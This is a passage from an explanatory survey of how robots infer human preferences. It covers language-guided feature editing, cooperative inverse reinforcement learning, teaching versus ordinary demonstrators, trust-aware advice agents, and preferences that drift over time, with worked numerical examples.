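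Most of this gap seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations rather than from better demonstrations. The robot applied its special weighting only after it had named a feature, because otherwise it had no way to identify what the person was attending to. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. With the weighting applied to all three conditions, naming the feature still gave the best result, but the differences were no longer significant.

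The explanation changed what people did, though not quite as intended. Their movements became less consistent on the features the robot hadn't mentioned, as one would expect if they were concentrating on something else. But their average distance from the named object hardly changed, and it varied more from person to person. Participants interpreted "uncertain about distance to the laptop" in two sensible ways. Some took it as a request to show how close the arm could safely work and moved nearer to the laptop, while others kept as far away as possible.

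The explanations didn't reduce people's workload ratings either, which were similar under all three approaches. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot's motion and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked watching the motion said it gave them a specific path to fix, although people who had watched it often misidentified the feature the robot was getting wrong.

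The explanation always named the right feature because the researchers chose it. A robot relying on its own diagnosis would sometimes be wrong, and the weighting would make the mistake worse by discounting good evidence about a feature the person had attended to. The robot would then ask them to concentrate more on that feature and less on the others. The study also didn't test people who are indifferent to the laptop, since the researchers had told everyone to avoid it.

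### Editing the feature list in words

A robot can name a feature only if the feature is on its list. In the study of physical corrections by Bobu and colleagues, a robot with a missing feature could learn to distrust its conclusions but couldn't supply what was missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a system called FLEX that lets the person do this by complaining. After a remark such as "Don't spill on my laptop", a language model edits the list in three steps:

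1. *Add.* The model checks whether the current features cover the remark. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code that measures it.
2. *Generalise.* The model works out the purpose behind the remark and, where it fits, widens a feature to cover other objects with the same relevant property. Distance from the laptop might become distance from electronics.
3. *Mask.* The model goes through the features one at a time and drops those that don't matter for the task.

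In FLEX, language determines only which features count, and demonstrations then set their weights by the maximum-entropy method. This division makes sense because "laptop" is easy to say and hard to demonstrate, but it discards some of what people say. If someone asks the robot to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX does not use the request to increase the weight, because the laptop is already on its list of features.

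The first tests used a simulated grid with hot appliances or dangerous terrain. Each scenario began with a feature list that was wrong in a known way. The table shows each method's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible).

| Edits the list needed | System that only adds | System that only masks | Language model rewrites the list in one go | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
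| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Each single-operation system did well on the fault it was built for and badly on most combinations. However, the researchers designed the scenarios around FLEX's own three operations, so the table can't show how often real feature lists have these faults. The comparison with a free rewrite is more informative. That method used the same language model, GPT-4o, and could in principle have made every edit, but breaking the job into steps gave more reliable results.

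In 105 separate trials of each operation, GPT-4o still made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. The model dates from 2024, and a current one might do better.

A longer test in a simulated tabletop scene shows that a robot can behave well with an incomplete list of features, then fail when the scene changes. At one stage, a phone overlaps the laptop. The robot has a feature only for the laptop, but any path that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone, so the person is satisfied. Someone then takes the laptop away, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. The person says "Don't spill on my phone too", and FLEX widens the feature to all electronics. Across five such stages and three tasks, FLEX reached a high reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

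Twelve people then typed their own corrections in three tasks with five stages each. They watched a simulated arm because some of the competing methods moved it erratically. The screen showed the robot's current motion beside the ideal one, and participants had to describe the difference, so they didn't choose the goal themselves. They rated FLEX above both single-operation systems for understanding their intent. Its ratings for doing the task and for leaving other behaviour alone were also significantly higher than those of the system that only adds features.

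In a separate check, the researchers combined the participants' remarks with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX recovered the assigned reward functions by the end of the sequence. So ordinary people's phrasing was good enough for the language model. The study leaves open whether those people could also have provided the demonstrations that set the weights.

### Using words to interpret a demonstration

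*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need the feature list that FLEX edits. Its reward function is a neural network that receives 19 raw numbers, such as the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. A network like this can easily learn coincidences from a handful of demonstrations. If the person's chair happened to be on the left whenever the cup swung right, the network may learn that the reward depends on the chair's position.

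To prevent this, a language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant to it. One way to use these marks is to delete the irrelevant numbers. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty during training:

total loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when an irrelevant number changes.

The number λ sets how heavily the network is penalized for responding to what the language model marked as irrelevant. If a mark is wrong, strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty. In simulations with perfect marks, deletion and the penalty both beat a network that received the instruction only as an extra input. When the marks came from GPT-4o, deletion did poorly, and more so as demonstrations accumulated, while the penalty still beat that network. On average, the penalty method needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than that network.

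Demonstrations can clarify instructions too. "Stay away" doesn't specify from what, but a demonstration that bends around the laptop when a straight path was available suggests that the person means the laptop. Given the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path, GPT-5 identified the intended meaning 76% of the time. With the vague instructions, 53% of the numbers that the model marked as relevant were in fact relevant. Clarification raised this to 71%, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start. But after clarification the model also missed 12% of the relevant numbers, slightly more than before, while it missed none with the clear instructions.

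On a real robot arm, the method reduced average regret by 45% compared with the network that received only the instruction. Two experts gave the 1,200 demonstrations for this test, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with three demonstrations from a beginner.

*QuickLAP* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a push accompanied by a remark. A push that lowers the cup may also twist the wrist, and the robot can use the remark "keep it lower" to work out which change the person meant. The system estimates from the words how far to shift the weights and how confident to be in that shift, then combines this with the physical correction. In simulated driving, it learned the weights more accurately than competing methods. A version that used only the words did almost as well, so the physical corrections added little accuracy in that test. They may matter more when the words are unreliable.

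Some remarks contain information that a language model can't easily supply. In Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues' *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a robot ran a fixed policy with no reward function to update. A person watched it fail and wrote a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", which the system converted into a brief nudge. After the researchers moved the robot's base, it succeeded at picking up and placing familiar objects in 10 of 30 attempts. One such sentence per failing run raised that to all 30. GPT-5 mini, given videos of failures in simulation and asked for the same kind of correction, didn't fix any of them.

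Kwon and colleagues attribute the difference to the person's sense of how large the error was and when it happened. Their comparison used a small model with a simple prompt, and they wrote the human corrections themselves. The robot learned nothing about what the person wanted, so each new task or change of scene required a new sentence.

### What the language model contributes

In most of these systems, the language model translates and also supplies a Bayesian prior about what people usually want. Nobody told FLEX that spilled coffee can ruin phones as well as laptops. Dennler, who worked on FLEX, explains in Chu's *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (2026) that people have written online about ruining phones and computers with liquid, and that language models learn this pattern. This prior accounts for much of the saving in data, since the robot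 no longer needs a demonstration for every kind of device.

A prior from a language model, like one learned from other users, makes people with unusual wishes give more demonstrations. Suppose a language model predicts that nearly everyone would protect the laptop, so the robot starts with a probability of 1% for w = 0 and splits the rest equally between w = 1 and w = 3. This person's laptop is old and broken, and they don't care what happens to it. With β = 2, they would have to take the direct path seven times in a row before w = 0 became the robot's most probable value. If the robot had started with a probability of zero for w = 0, no number of demonstrations would be enough.

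The systems differ in how easily a person can overrule the prior. Contrary evidence can outweigh Hwang and colleagues' penalty. Merker and colleagues' filter is stricter. It keeps only the features "a typical human would consider necessary", and its prompt has the model leave out any feature whose relevance is unclear. If someone wants the coffee kept away from the apple, the robot would never ask about it, however inconsistent or careful their demonstrations are. FLEX can restore a missing feature after a complaint, but the person first has to notice that something is wrong, and a robot with the wrong features can behave perfectly until somebody rearranges the table, as in the example of the phone behind the laptop.

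How many people this affects depends on how much their preferences vary. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let twelve participants teach their own preferences, which is rare in this field. One question was how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person. Six participants wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six had five different variations on it. For distance from a stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. Some of these differences may be slight, and twelve people are too few for a reliable percentage. Still, for the sharp utensil, a prior fitted to the most common answer would have been wrong in some respect for about half of them.

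Their method relied on questions about single features instead of a language model. Participants rated the results well above the unadjusted feature, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers per feature. Only the participants knew what they wanted, so there was no ground-truth reward to score against. Fifty answers for a single feature is a lot to ask, which makes a ready-made prior attractive.

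None of the tests of language-model priors included a user who had an unusual preference and didn't mention it. Merker and colleagues' simulated people never cared about the extra objects. The preferences assigned in FLEX were all common sense: keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper, and a bowling ball away from wine glasses. The one odd request in its coffee sequence, to go near the bowl, was scripted as the user's mistake. The paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences, but doesn't measure how much.

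Hwang and colleagues come closest to testing unusual preferences. Their 242 simulated preferences include wanting the coffee close to the laptop as well as away from it, and their method beat the alternatives on average across them. But the method was also given an instruction that specified which the person wanted. A language model can follow a strange request if someone states it, but people are less likely to state a wish they don't realise is strange, or to mention that they don't mind something most people mind.

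Merker and colleagues suggest that before a robot requests any demonstrations, it could ask whether each feature it is uncertain about matters. To help people with unusual wishes, these questions would have to include the features that the language model was about to discard. Asking eight yes-or-no questions, one for each of eight features, would take less time than a few demonstrations with a heavy arm.

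## Studies of people and robots sharing a task

A robot arm still does the job by itself when someone corrects it, but when a person and a robot share a job, what each of them does depends on the other. A cook who sees the robot slicing tomatoes may start on the bread simply because nobody else has, so that choice is weaker evidence of the meal they want than it would be if they were cooking alone. The person also benefits if the robot understands what they want, so they may choose an action partly to teach it, which they would have no reason to do if the robot weren't watching.

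### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Each player has a set of actions, and the next state depends on what both of them do. At every step both players receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns about it by watching the human act.

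The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, rather than to copy the human's desires. For example, someone's behaviour in the morning may reveal that they want coffee, and the robot should then help them get it, not want coffee for itself. Because they share one reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so neither has to be added to the game as a separate goal.

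Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and that the robot expects the person to make whatever is worth most on their own turn.

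| Person makes | Robot infers | Robot makes | Value of person's items | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | θ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is the best choice for someone working alone, but it leads the robot to infer that the person strongly prefers staples. Making one of each gives the person 0.02 less from their own work but 4.10 more from the robot's better choice. The robot's estimate is still slightly wrong in the second row, but the robot makes the right things.

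The same trade-off determines when teaching is worthwhile. If the person makes two staples and the robot makes 90, the total value is 92(1 − θ). If the person makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each, the total value is 51. Making one of each is therefore better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, making two paperclips is better once θ passes about 0.554. Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

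The best demonstration for a robot can therefore differ from the best way to do the task, even when the robot isn't expecting to be taught. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions and either three or ten features. The learner used the maximum-entropy method. An ordinary demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the learner found out little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator chose its path by maximising

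θ · φ(τ) − η |φ_θ − φ(τ)|²,

where φ_θ is the feature totals that the learner would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much teaching counts relative to reward. In the published example, this demonstrator visited both of the rewarding areas. Teaching led to lower regret and more accurate reward functions with three features and with ten.

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the learner would interpret each path, an advantage few people would have. The optimal solution to the game makes the stronger assumption that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human player, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible strategies.

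In their worked examples, the players take turns. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a human and a learner who act at the same time, and proves that some environments are ideal for learning the reward.

### Solving larger games

The best joint strategy is hard to compute because a plan for the human has to specify what they would do under every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which θ is the recipe the human wants. With two ingredients, the human can prepare either one or do nothing at each step. With these three options, there are 3² = 9 ways to assign an action to each recipe if there are two recipes, and 3⁶ = 729 if there are six.

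The shortcut relies on the human knowing everything relevant. Once the planner has a candidate plan for the robot, it can calculate how the human would respond under each recipe and ignore all the other rules. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the problem with six in 0.3 seconds. The new method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the planner has a model of how the human's choices depend on the value of each action.

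In some of the solutions, the human signals subtly to the robot. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). Both recipes use bread and meat, so the robot learns little from seeing the human prepare them. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting wastes time, but it lets the robot infer that the human wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have started with the tomatoes.

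In simulations with three ingredients, this joint solution always produced the right meal. A robot failed up to half the time when it learned from a human who acted as if alone. With four recipes, teams succeeded more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught, even if that human made mistakes. Without teaching, they succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational human and 40% with an error-prone one.

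A game with six recipes is still very small. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the approach up to a building game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. That is too many to list, so a neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses those predictions to search ahead. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation and by standard reinforcement learning. In a study with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. The assistant in this game has to infer what the person wants to build, so the result doesn't show that the method can learn how someone weighs one concern against another.

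### When the robot wrongly expects to be taught

A robot that expects to be taught draws stronger conclusions from each action, which is a problem if the person is just doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed.

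Suppose the robot initially gives a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. The probability falls to one third if the robot expects ordinary behaviour and to zero if it expects teaching, even though half of the ordinary people who were allowed on the grass would also have taken the pavement.

This false certainty could matter in the three-path coffee task. A person with w = 3 who isn't trying to teach takes the slight detour about a third of the time. A robot that expects flawless teaching would take this as proof that w = 1, because someone with w = 3 could have shown their preference more clearly by taking the wide detour. If a box then blocked the slight detour, the robot would carry the coffee over the laptop. A robot that expected ordinary behaviour would still give w = 3 a probability of 33% and take the wide detour.

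Milli and Dragan prove that, whatever the task, wrongly expecting teaching is at least as bad as failing to expect it. The four possible teams rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot expects ordinary behaviour.
3. The person behaves ordinarily, and the robot expects ordinary behaviour.
4. The person behaves ordinarily, and the robot expects teaching.

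The proof compares each team with the next. Team 1 does at least as well as team 2 because its robot responds optimally to a teacher. Team 2 does at least as well as team 3 because teaching, by definition, improves the result when the robot expects ordinary behaviour. Team 3 does at least as well as team 4 because its robot responds optimally to an ordinary person.

Under the theorem, a robot can still do better by expecting teaching if enough people teach. Suppose the four teams succeed 95%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Expecting teaching then gains 15 percentage points with teachers and loses 10 with everyone else, so it is the better policy if more than 40% of people teach.

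Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment by other researchers. Each person steered through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. In one condition, the original experimenters asked people only to score points. In the other, they told each demonstrator that another person would learn from seeing the demonstration, and that the demonstrator would also receive the points this learner scored.

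The results matched the theorem's prediction about the two mistakes. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the robot that expected ordinary behaviour, though the difference wasn't significant. Expecting teaching did help when the researchers replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers didn't behave as the model assumed.

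Part of that gap arose because the teaching model was the better description for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop would still have left the robot that expected teaching ahead, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

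A more realistic blend of the two models predicted people's actions much better but didn't make the robot's inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. In their example, the robot's prior is wrong: it assumes that two preferences are equally common when one is twice as common as the other. A flawed model of the human happens to compensate for this error, so the robot infers preferences more accurately with that model than with a perfectly accurate one.

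Malik and colleagues got a more favourable result in a pilot study with twelve people who played the cooking game with virtual robots. Over all the games, the robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It had a clear advantage with five possible recipes and none with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve people preferred it. However, the researchers had told everyone which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught, which may have influenced how people acted and how they rated the robots. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both.

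The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. People in the cooking game knew that the robot expected teaching, and they had only one action to convey what they wanted. People in the grid study were teaching another human and could take long, winding routes. Telling users how the robot will interpret them may therefore work better than having the robot guess whether they are teaching, but a pilot with twelve people can't establish that.

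### Predicting a partner's next task

In studies where people and robots share a task, inferring what the person wants has improved people's opinions of the robot more consistently than it has improved the team's results. Much depends on the robot used for comparison, since inference more easily outperforms one that has no information about what its partner is doing than one with a sensible fixed plan.

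The clearest gain in performance comes from a task where the robot only had to infer where its partner was heading. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) analysed data from 196 people who played an online game. A human figure and a robot had to visit five or six locations on a screen as quickly as possible. Either could complete some of the tasks alone, but others required both to be there.

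Each person worked with three robots. A *fixed* robot made a plan at the start and changed it only when it became unworkable. A *reactive* robot made a new plan each time the person reached a location. A *predictive* robot used the Boltzmann model to infer the person's destination while they were still moving, assuming that positions closer to a goal were more valuable to someone heading there. It then calculated the fastest way to divide the remaining tasks, assuming the person would finish the inferred task first, and repeated the calculation as they moved. For half of the participants, the predictive robot's inference was perfect because it received the person's destination directly.

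| Comparison | Time saved per round | Increase in rating (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive robot over fixed robot | 0.52 seconds | 0.72 |
| Predictive robot over reactive robot | 0.47 seconds | 0.91 |
| Perfect predictive robot over reactive robot | 0.69 seconds | 1.44 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The predictive robot guessed the person's destination wrong 27% of the time on average, yet it saved about two thirds as much time as it would have with perfect knowledge. Wrong guesses did limited damage because the robot corrected them as soon as the person's path made the destination clearer. The person and the robot also went for the same one-person task less often, 8.6% of the time with the predictive robot compared with 14.6% with the reactive one and 18.1% with the fixed one.

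The savings are small, and the researchers chose layouts where simulations had predicted large differences, in either direction, between the reactive and predictive robots. Participants only clicked on a destination, and the program moved their figure along a preset curve, so the robot never had to interpret a real person's movements. The robot also had the reward function from the start, because the task was simply to finish quickly. The study supports inferring a partner's immediate goal, which is much easier than inferring the reward weights behind it.

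### Sorting people into types

A robot can learn what a new partner wants more quickly by starting from what earlier partners wanted. Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied this idea in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015) to an industrial robot that holds a box while a person refinishes one of its surfaces. People differ in where they want the box and how they want it tilted.

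Fifteen people first showed how they would like the work to go, by specifying the robot's actions as well as their own. The method then had three stages:

1. *Group the demonstrations.* An algorithm sorted the sequences by which action tended to follow which, and found four types of user. The types differed in whether the box went left or right and whether the robot tilted and lowered it.
2. *Learn a reward function for each type.* For this the researchers used Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm.
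3. *Identify the new partner's type during the work.* The robot kept a probability for each type, updated it from the partner's hand movements, and chose actions that allowed for its remaining uncertainty.

A new partner therefore didn't have to teach the robot a whole reward function, only give it enough evidence to choose between four.

The researchers tested the system on 36 other people and analysed the data from 30. Each person also worked with a robot that obeyed spoken commands, and with one that used the same planning method but with types and reward functions that an expert had written by hand. People took an average of 102.8 seconds to finish the work with learned rewards, 111.4 with handwritten rewards and 107.4 with spoken commands, but these differences were not statistically significant.

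The averages cover four working positions per person, and the faster method differed between them. On the far left, a few simple commands brought the box to a comfortable place, and commanding the robot was faster than letting the learned system infer the person's type. On the far right and in one of the middle positions, people struggled to work out which commands would put the box where they wanted it, and the learned system was faster. Inference saved time when people knew what they wanted but found it hard to express as robot movements. Finishing times also varied less between people with the learned system, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds compared with 33 for spoken commands, which makes factory work easier to schedule.

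Participants rated the learned system as more responsive than the handwritten one. Nikolaidis and colleagues credit the algorithm's better grouping of people. It grouped them by their whole sequence of actions, while the expert had grouped them by where they ended up. The ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that inverse reinforcement learning produced better reward functions than the expert did. Some participants liked being in charge, and those who were quicker at giving commands tended to like commanding the robot more.

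Sorting people into types works only if new partners resemble earlier ones. The experiment made that resemblance more likely, because the researchers told people where to stand, which largely determined where they needed the box. The method would still have assigned a partner to one of the four groups even if that partner had wanted something that none of the fifteen demonstrators wanted.

### Learning a partner's route

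van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024), in *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, had people choose their own preferences and start with a robot that knew nothing about them. A person and a robot arm carried a clothes hanger together between three hanging points. The robot had to infer both the person's *intention*, meaning which point they were heading for, and their *preference*, meaning the order in which they liked to move across, move down and rotate the hanger. Between them, the 24 participants chose nine different preferences.

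The researchers compared two robots. The *Learner* used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the person's reward function, with a separate prediction for each possible destination. The robot's own reward function was distinct from this estimate. It penalised the robot by 1 for an action that the person resisted and by 0.33 for doing nothing when it could have helped, so waiting was the better choice when the person's destination was uncertain. The *Imitator* did not represent destinations and repeated the last action it had recorded the person taking in the same place after leaving from the same hanging point.

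Each person moved the hanger nine times with each robot. The Imitator did better on the third move, which repeated the first exactly. The Learner took more correct actions on most of the others. A simulation of a similar task, in which moving a wheel between three supports required two pairs of hands, shows why. Even after the Imitator had seen every route, it had a 50% chance of taking one wrong action per move, where the routes to the two possible destinations divided. The Learner settled on good behaviour within four to eight moves.

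People found the task easier with the Learner (p = 0.006), thought it better understood where they wanted to go (p = 0.007), and trusted it more (p = 0.031). These were one-sided tests on twelve questions, and a strict correction for that many tests would require p below about 0.004, so the ratings are only suggestive.

The Learner didn't reduce physical effort. People generally exerted more total force when either robot was more active, even if its actions were correct. Many participants found the robot's straight-line movements unnatural, and several wanted it to go faster. The robot had learned the order of the steps but not how people liked to carry them out, so people pulled against it even when it was moving to the right place.

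Van der Spaa and colleagues also calculated what a standard maximum-entropy learner would have done in the same situations. It used the same features but had no separate model of the person's behaviour. It would have taken more correct actions than the Imitator in most moves, but also more wrong ones in all except one. To be a good partner, the robot had to predict what the person would do next and hold back when their destination was unclear, as well as learn a reward function.

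### Learned weights and trust

Preferences are also harder to infer when a robot gives advice, because people may follow the advice out of trust and not because it matches what they want. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes two experiments on this problem. In each mission, a student played a soldier searching 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At every site, a computer agent recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or going straight in, which risked injury. The agent had to infer how much the student valued health relative to time.

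Its human model assumes that the person follows a recommendation outright with a probability equal to their trust, t, and otherwise makes a Boltzmann-rational choice of their own:

P(follows the recommendation) = t + (1 − t)q,

where q is the probability of making that choice unprompted. Suppose the agent recommends the armoured robot. Someone who cares mainly about health would choose it 90% of the time anyway, and someone who cares mainly about time would choose it 10% of the time. If trust is 0.8, these two people accept the recommendation 98% and 82% of the time, so an acceptance is only 1.2 times as likely from the first person as from the second. If trust is 0.2, the ratio is 3.3. A refusal is nine times as likely from the second person in either case. An agent that people trust therefore learns very little when they agree with it, and most of its information comes from their refusals.

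Every participant worked with three agents. One did no learning and assumed that the person shared its weights. Another learned the person's weights and used them to predict behaviour and trust, but still based its advice on its own weights. The third learned the person's weights and adopted them. In the first experiment, with 30 people, learning started from a prior based on data from similar students. In the second, with 24 people, learning started with every weight equally likely.

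| Measure | Experiment | Never learned | Learned but kept its own weights | Adopted learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | Good prior | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | Uniform prior | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Good prior | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| | Uniform prior | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1 to 7) | Good prior | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
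| | Uniform prior | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Team performance | Good prior | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| | Uniform prior | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With a good prior, adopting the person's weights brought no benefit, and people were significantly less willing to rely on the agent that adopted them than on the one that never learned. Bhat and Shi suggest that small adjustments made the adapting agent harder to predict. With a uniform prior, adopting the learned weights significantly increased trust, agreement and willingness to rely on the agent, and people felt less frustrated. Learning the weights without acting on them made little difference.

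Team performance combined the health and time left at the end, weighted by what each person had said they cared about. It didn't differ significantly between the agents in either experiment, although people trusted the adaptive agent more in the second.

The agent that never learned also did far worse in the second experiment than in the first, with average trust of 0.42 instead of 0.73. A different starting belief about the person can't fully explain this, since that agent doesn't update its belief. Its fixed weights must have suited people less well. The second experiment therefore shows that learning can make up for a bad guess about people's priorities. In the first, a good guess about the average student was just as effective as learning. Most of these students cared more about health than time, so the average was a good guess for nearly everyone, but it would be a poor one in a group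 with more varied priorities.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and Shi, 2024) reports later simulations in which matching the person's weights was important for trust when the overall risk in the task was high. An agent that adapted to the person maintained trust whatever that person cared about.

Matching the person's weights was enough in this task because the person and the agent were choosing between the same two actions. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) points out that matching weights isn't enough when the two do separate jobs. For example, a robot that knows exactly how a cook weighs speed against neatness could still be a poor partner if it misjudges which of them should wash up.

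In all of these studies, the robot learns about the person, but the person also has to learn about the robot. Yuan and colleagues examined both kinds of learning in a 2022 study, which Bhat and Shi summarise. A person who knew the true reward function supervised a group of worker robots and corrected their behaviour. The robots inferred the reward function from the corrections, while the supervisor tried to work out what the robots had inferred so far and chose further corrections accordingly. The researchers found evidence that both the robots and the supervisor learned. A supervisor who knows what the robots have already learned can use the few corrections available to fix what the robots still have wrong.

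## When the person's preferences change

Nearly all the methods so far give the person one set of weights and treat every demonstration as evidence about it. Someone who works beside a robot for months may come to want something else, and the robot then has to decide how much of what it learned still holds. Suppose a person who has always carried the coffee straight past the laptop starts taking the wide detour. At least four explanations fit:

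- *A new goal.* They are taking the cup to a different seat, and the wide path is simply the way there. The robot should work out the destination afresh each time and keep its weights.
- *A trade-off that depends on context.* They have always gone direct with a lidded cup and wide with an open one, and lately they have been using open cups. The robot needs a feature for the lid, and it should keep what it learned earlier because the lids may come back.
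- *Gradual drift.* They have become a little more careful every week. Recent demonstrations now count for more than old ones.
- *Change caused by the robot.* The robot spilled a cup last month, or the person has picked up its habit of going wide. If the robot adapts, it may push the change further.

A tired person might also change what they do without changing what they want. The robot can't determine from a few detours which explanation is right.

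### The cost of assuming a fixed reward

In the three-path example, suppose the person takes the direct path ten times and then switches permanently to the wide detour because their weight on exposure has jumped from w = 0 to w = 3. The robot assumes that w never changes, uses β = 2, and initially treats w = 0, 1 and 3 as equally likely.

| Wide detours since the switch | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
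| 0 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 68% | 32% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 35% | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 61% | 39% |
| 21 | under 0.1% | 29% | 71% |

The robot favours w = 1 after five detours, but it doesn't favour w = 3 until after 21. A direct path is about 15 times as likely from someone with w = 1 as from someone with w = 3, while a wide detour is only 3.7 times as likely from someone with w = 3 as from someone with w = 1. It therefore takes about two detours to cancel each direct path. After a hundred direct paths, the robot would need 204 detours to favour w = 3.

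Halfway through, the robot is 99.9% sure that w = 1, a weight the person has never had. Someone with w = 1 would take the slight detour more often than any other path, and would have about a one in 200,000 chance of never taking it in 20 trips, yet this person never has. A robot that checked how well its best explanation fitted the trips would detect the problem, but Bayes' rule with a fixed w doesn't include this check. It also ignores the order of the trips, so ten direct paths followed by ten larger detours lead to the same conclusion as twenty trips that alternate between the two.

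Suppose the robot carries a cup after each demonstration, choosing its path using the most probable preference weight. After the switch, it takes the direct path four times, with a regret of 1.6 each time relative to the wide detour. It then takes the slight detour sixteen times, with a regret of 0.3 each time. The total regret is 4 × 1.6 + 16 × 0.3 = 11.2.

### Forgetting old evidence

The simplest remedy is to keep only the most recent observations. If the robot keeps the last five, it favours w = 3 after four detours instead of 21, and the regret falls from 11.2 to 2.2. But it then has little evidence about people whose preferences haven't changed. After five slight detours, it gives w = 1 a probability of only 77%, and no combination of five choices can raise that above about 85%. A robot that remembered 20 slight detours would be 99.6% sure of w = 1.

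A short memory also makes the robot mistake ordinary variation in a person's choices for a change in their preferences. The last column of the table shows how often the robot would favour the wrong weight if the person's weight stayed at w = 1 and they chose according to the Boltzmann formula.

| Observations kept | Detours before the robot favours w = 3 | Chance of misjudging a person who hasn't changed |
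|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 1 | 54% |
| Last 5 | 4 | 27% |
| Last 10 | 7 | 16% |
| All | 21 | Shrinks towards zero |

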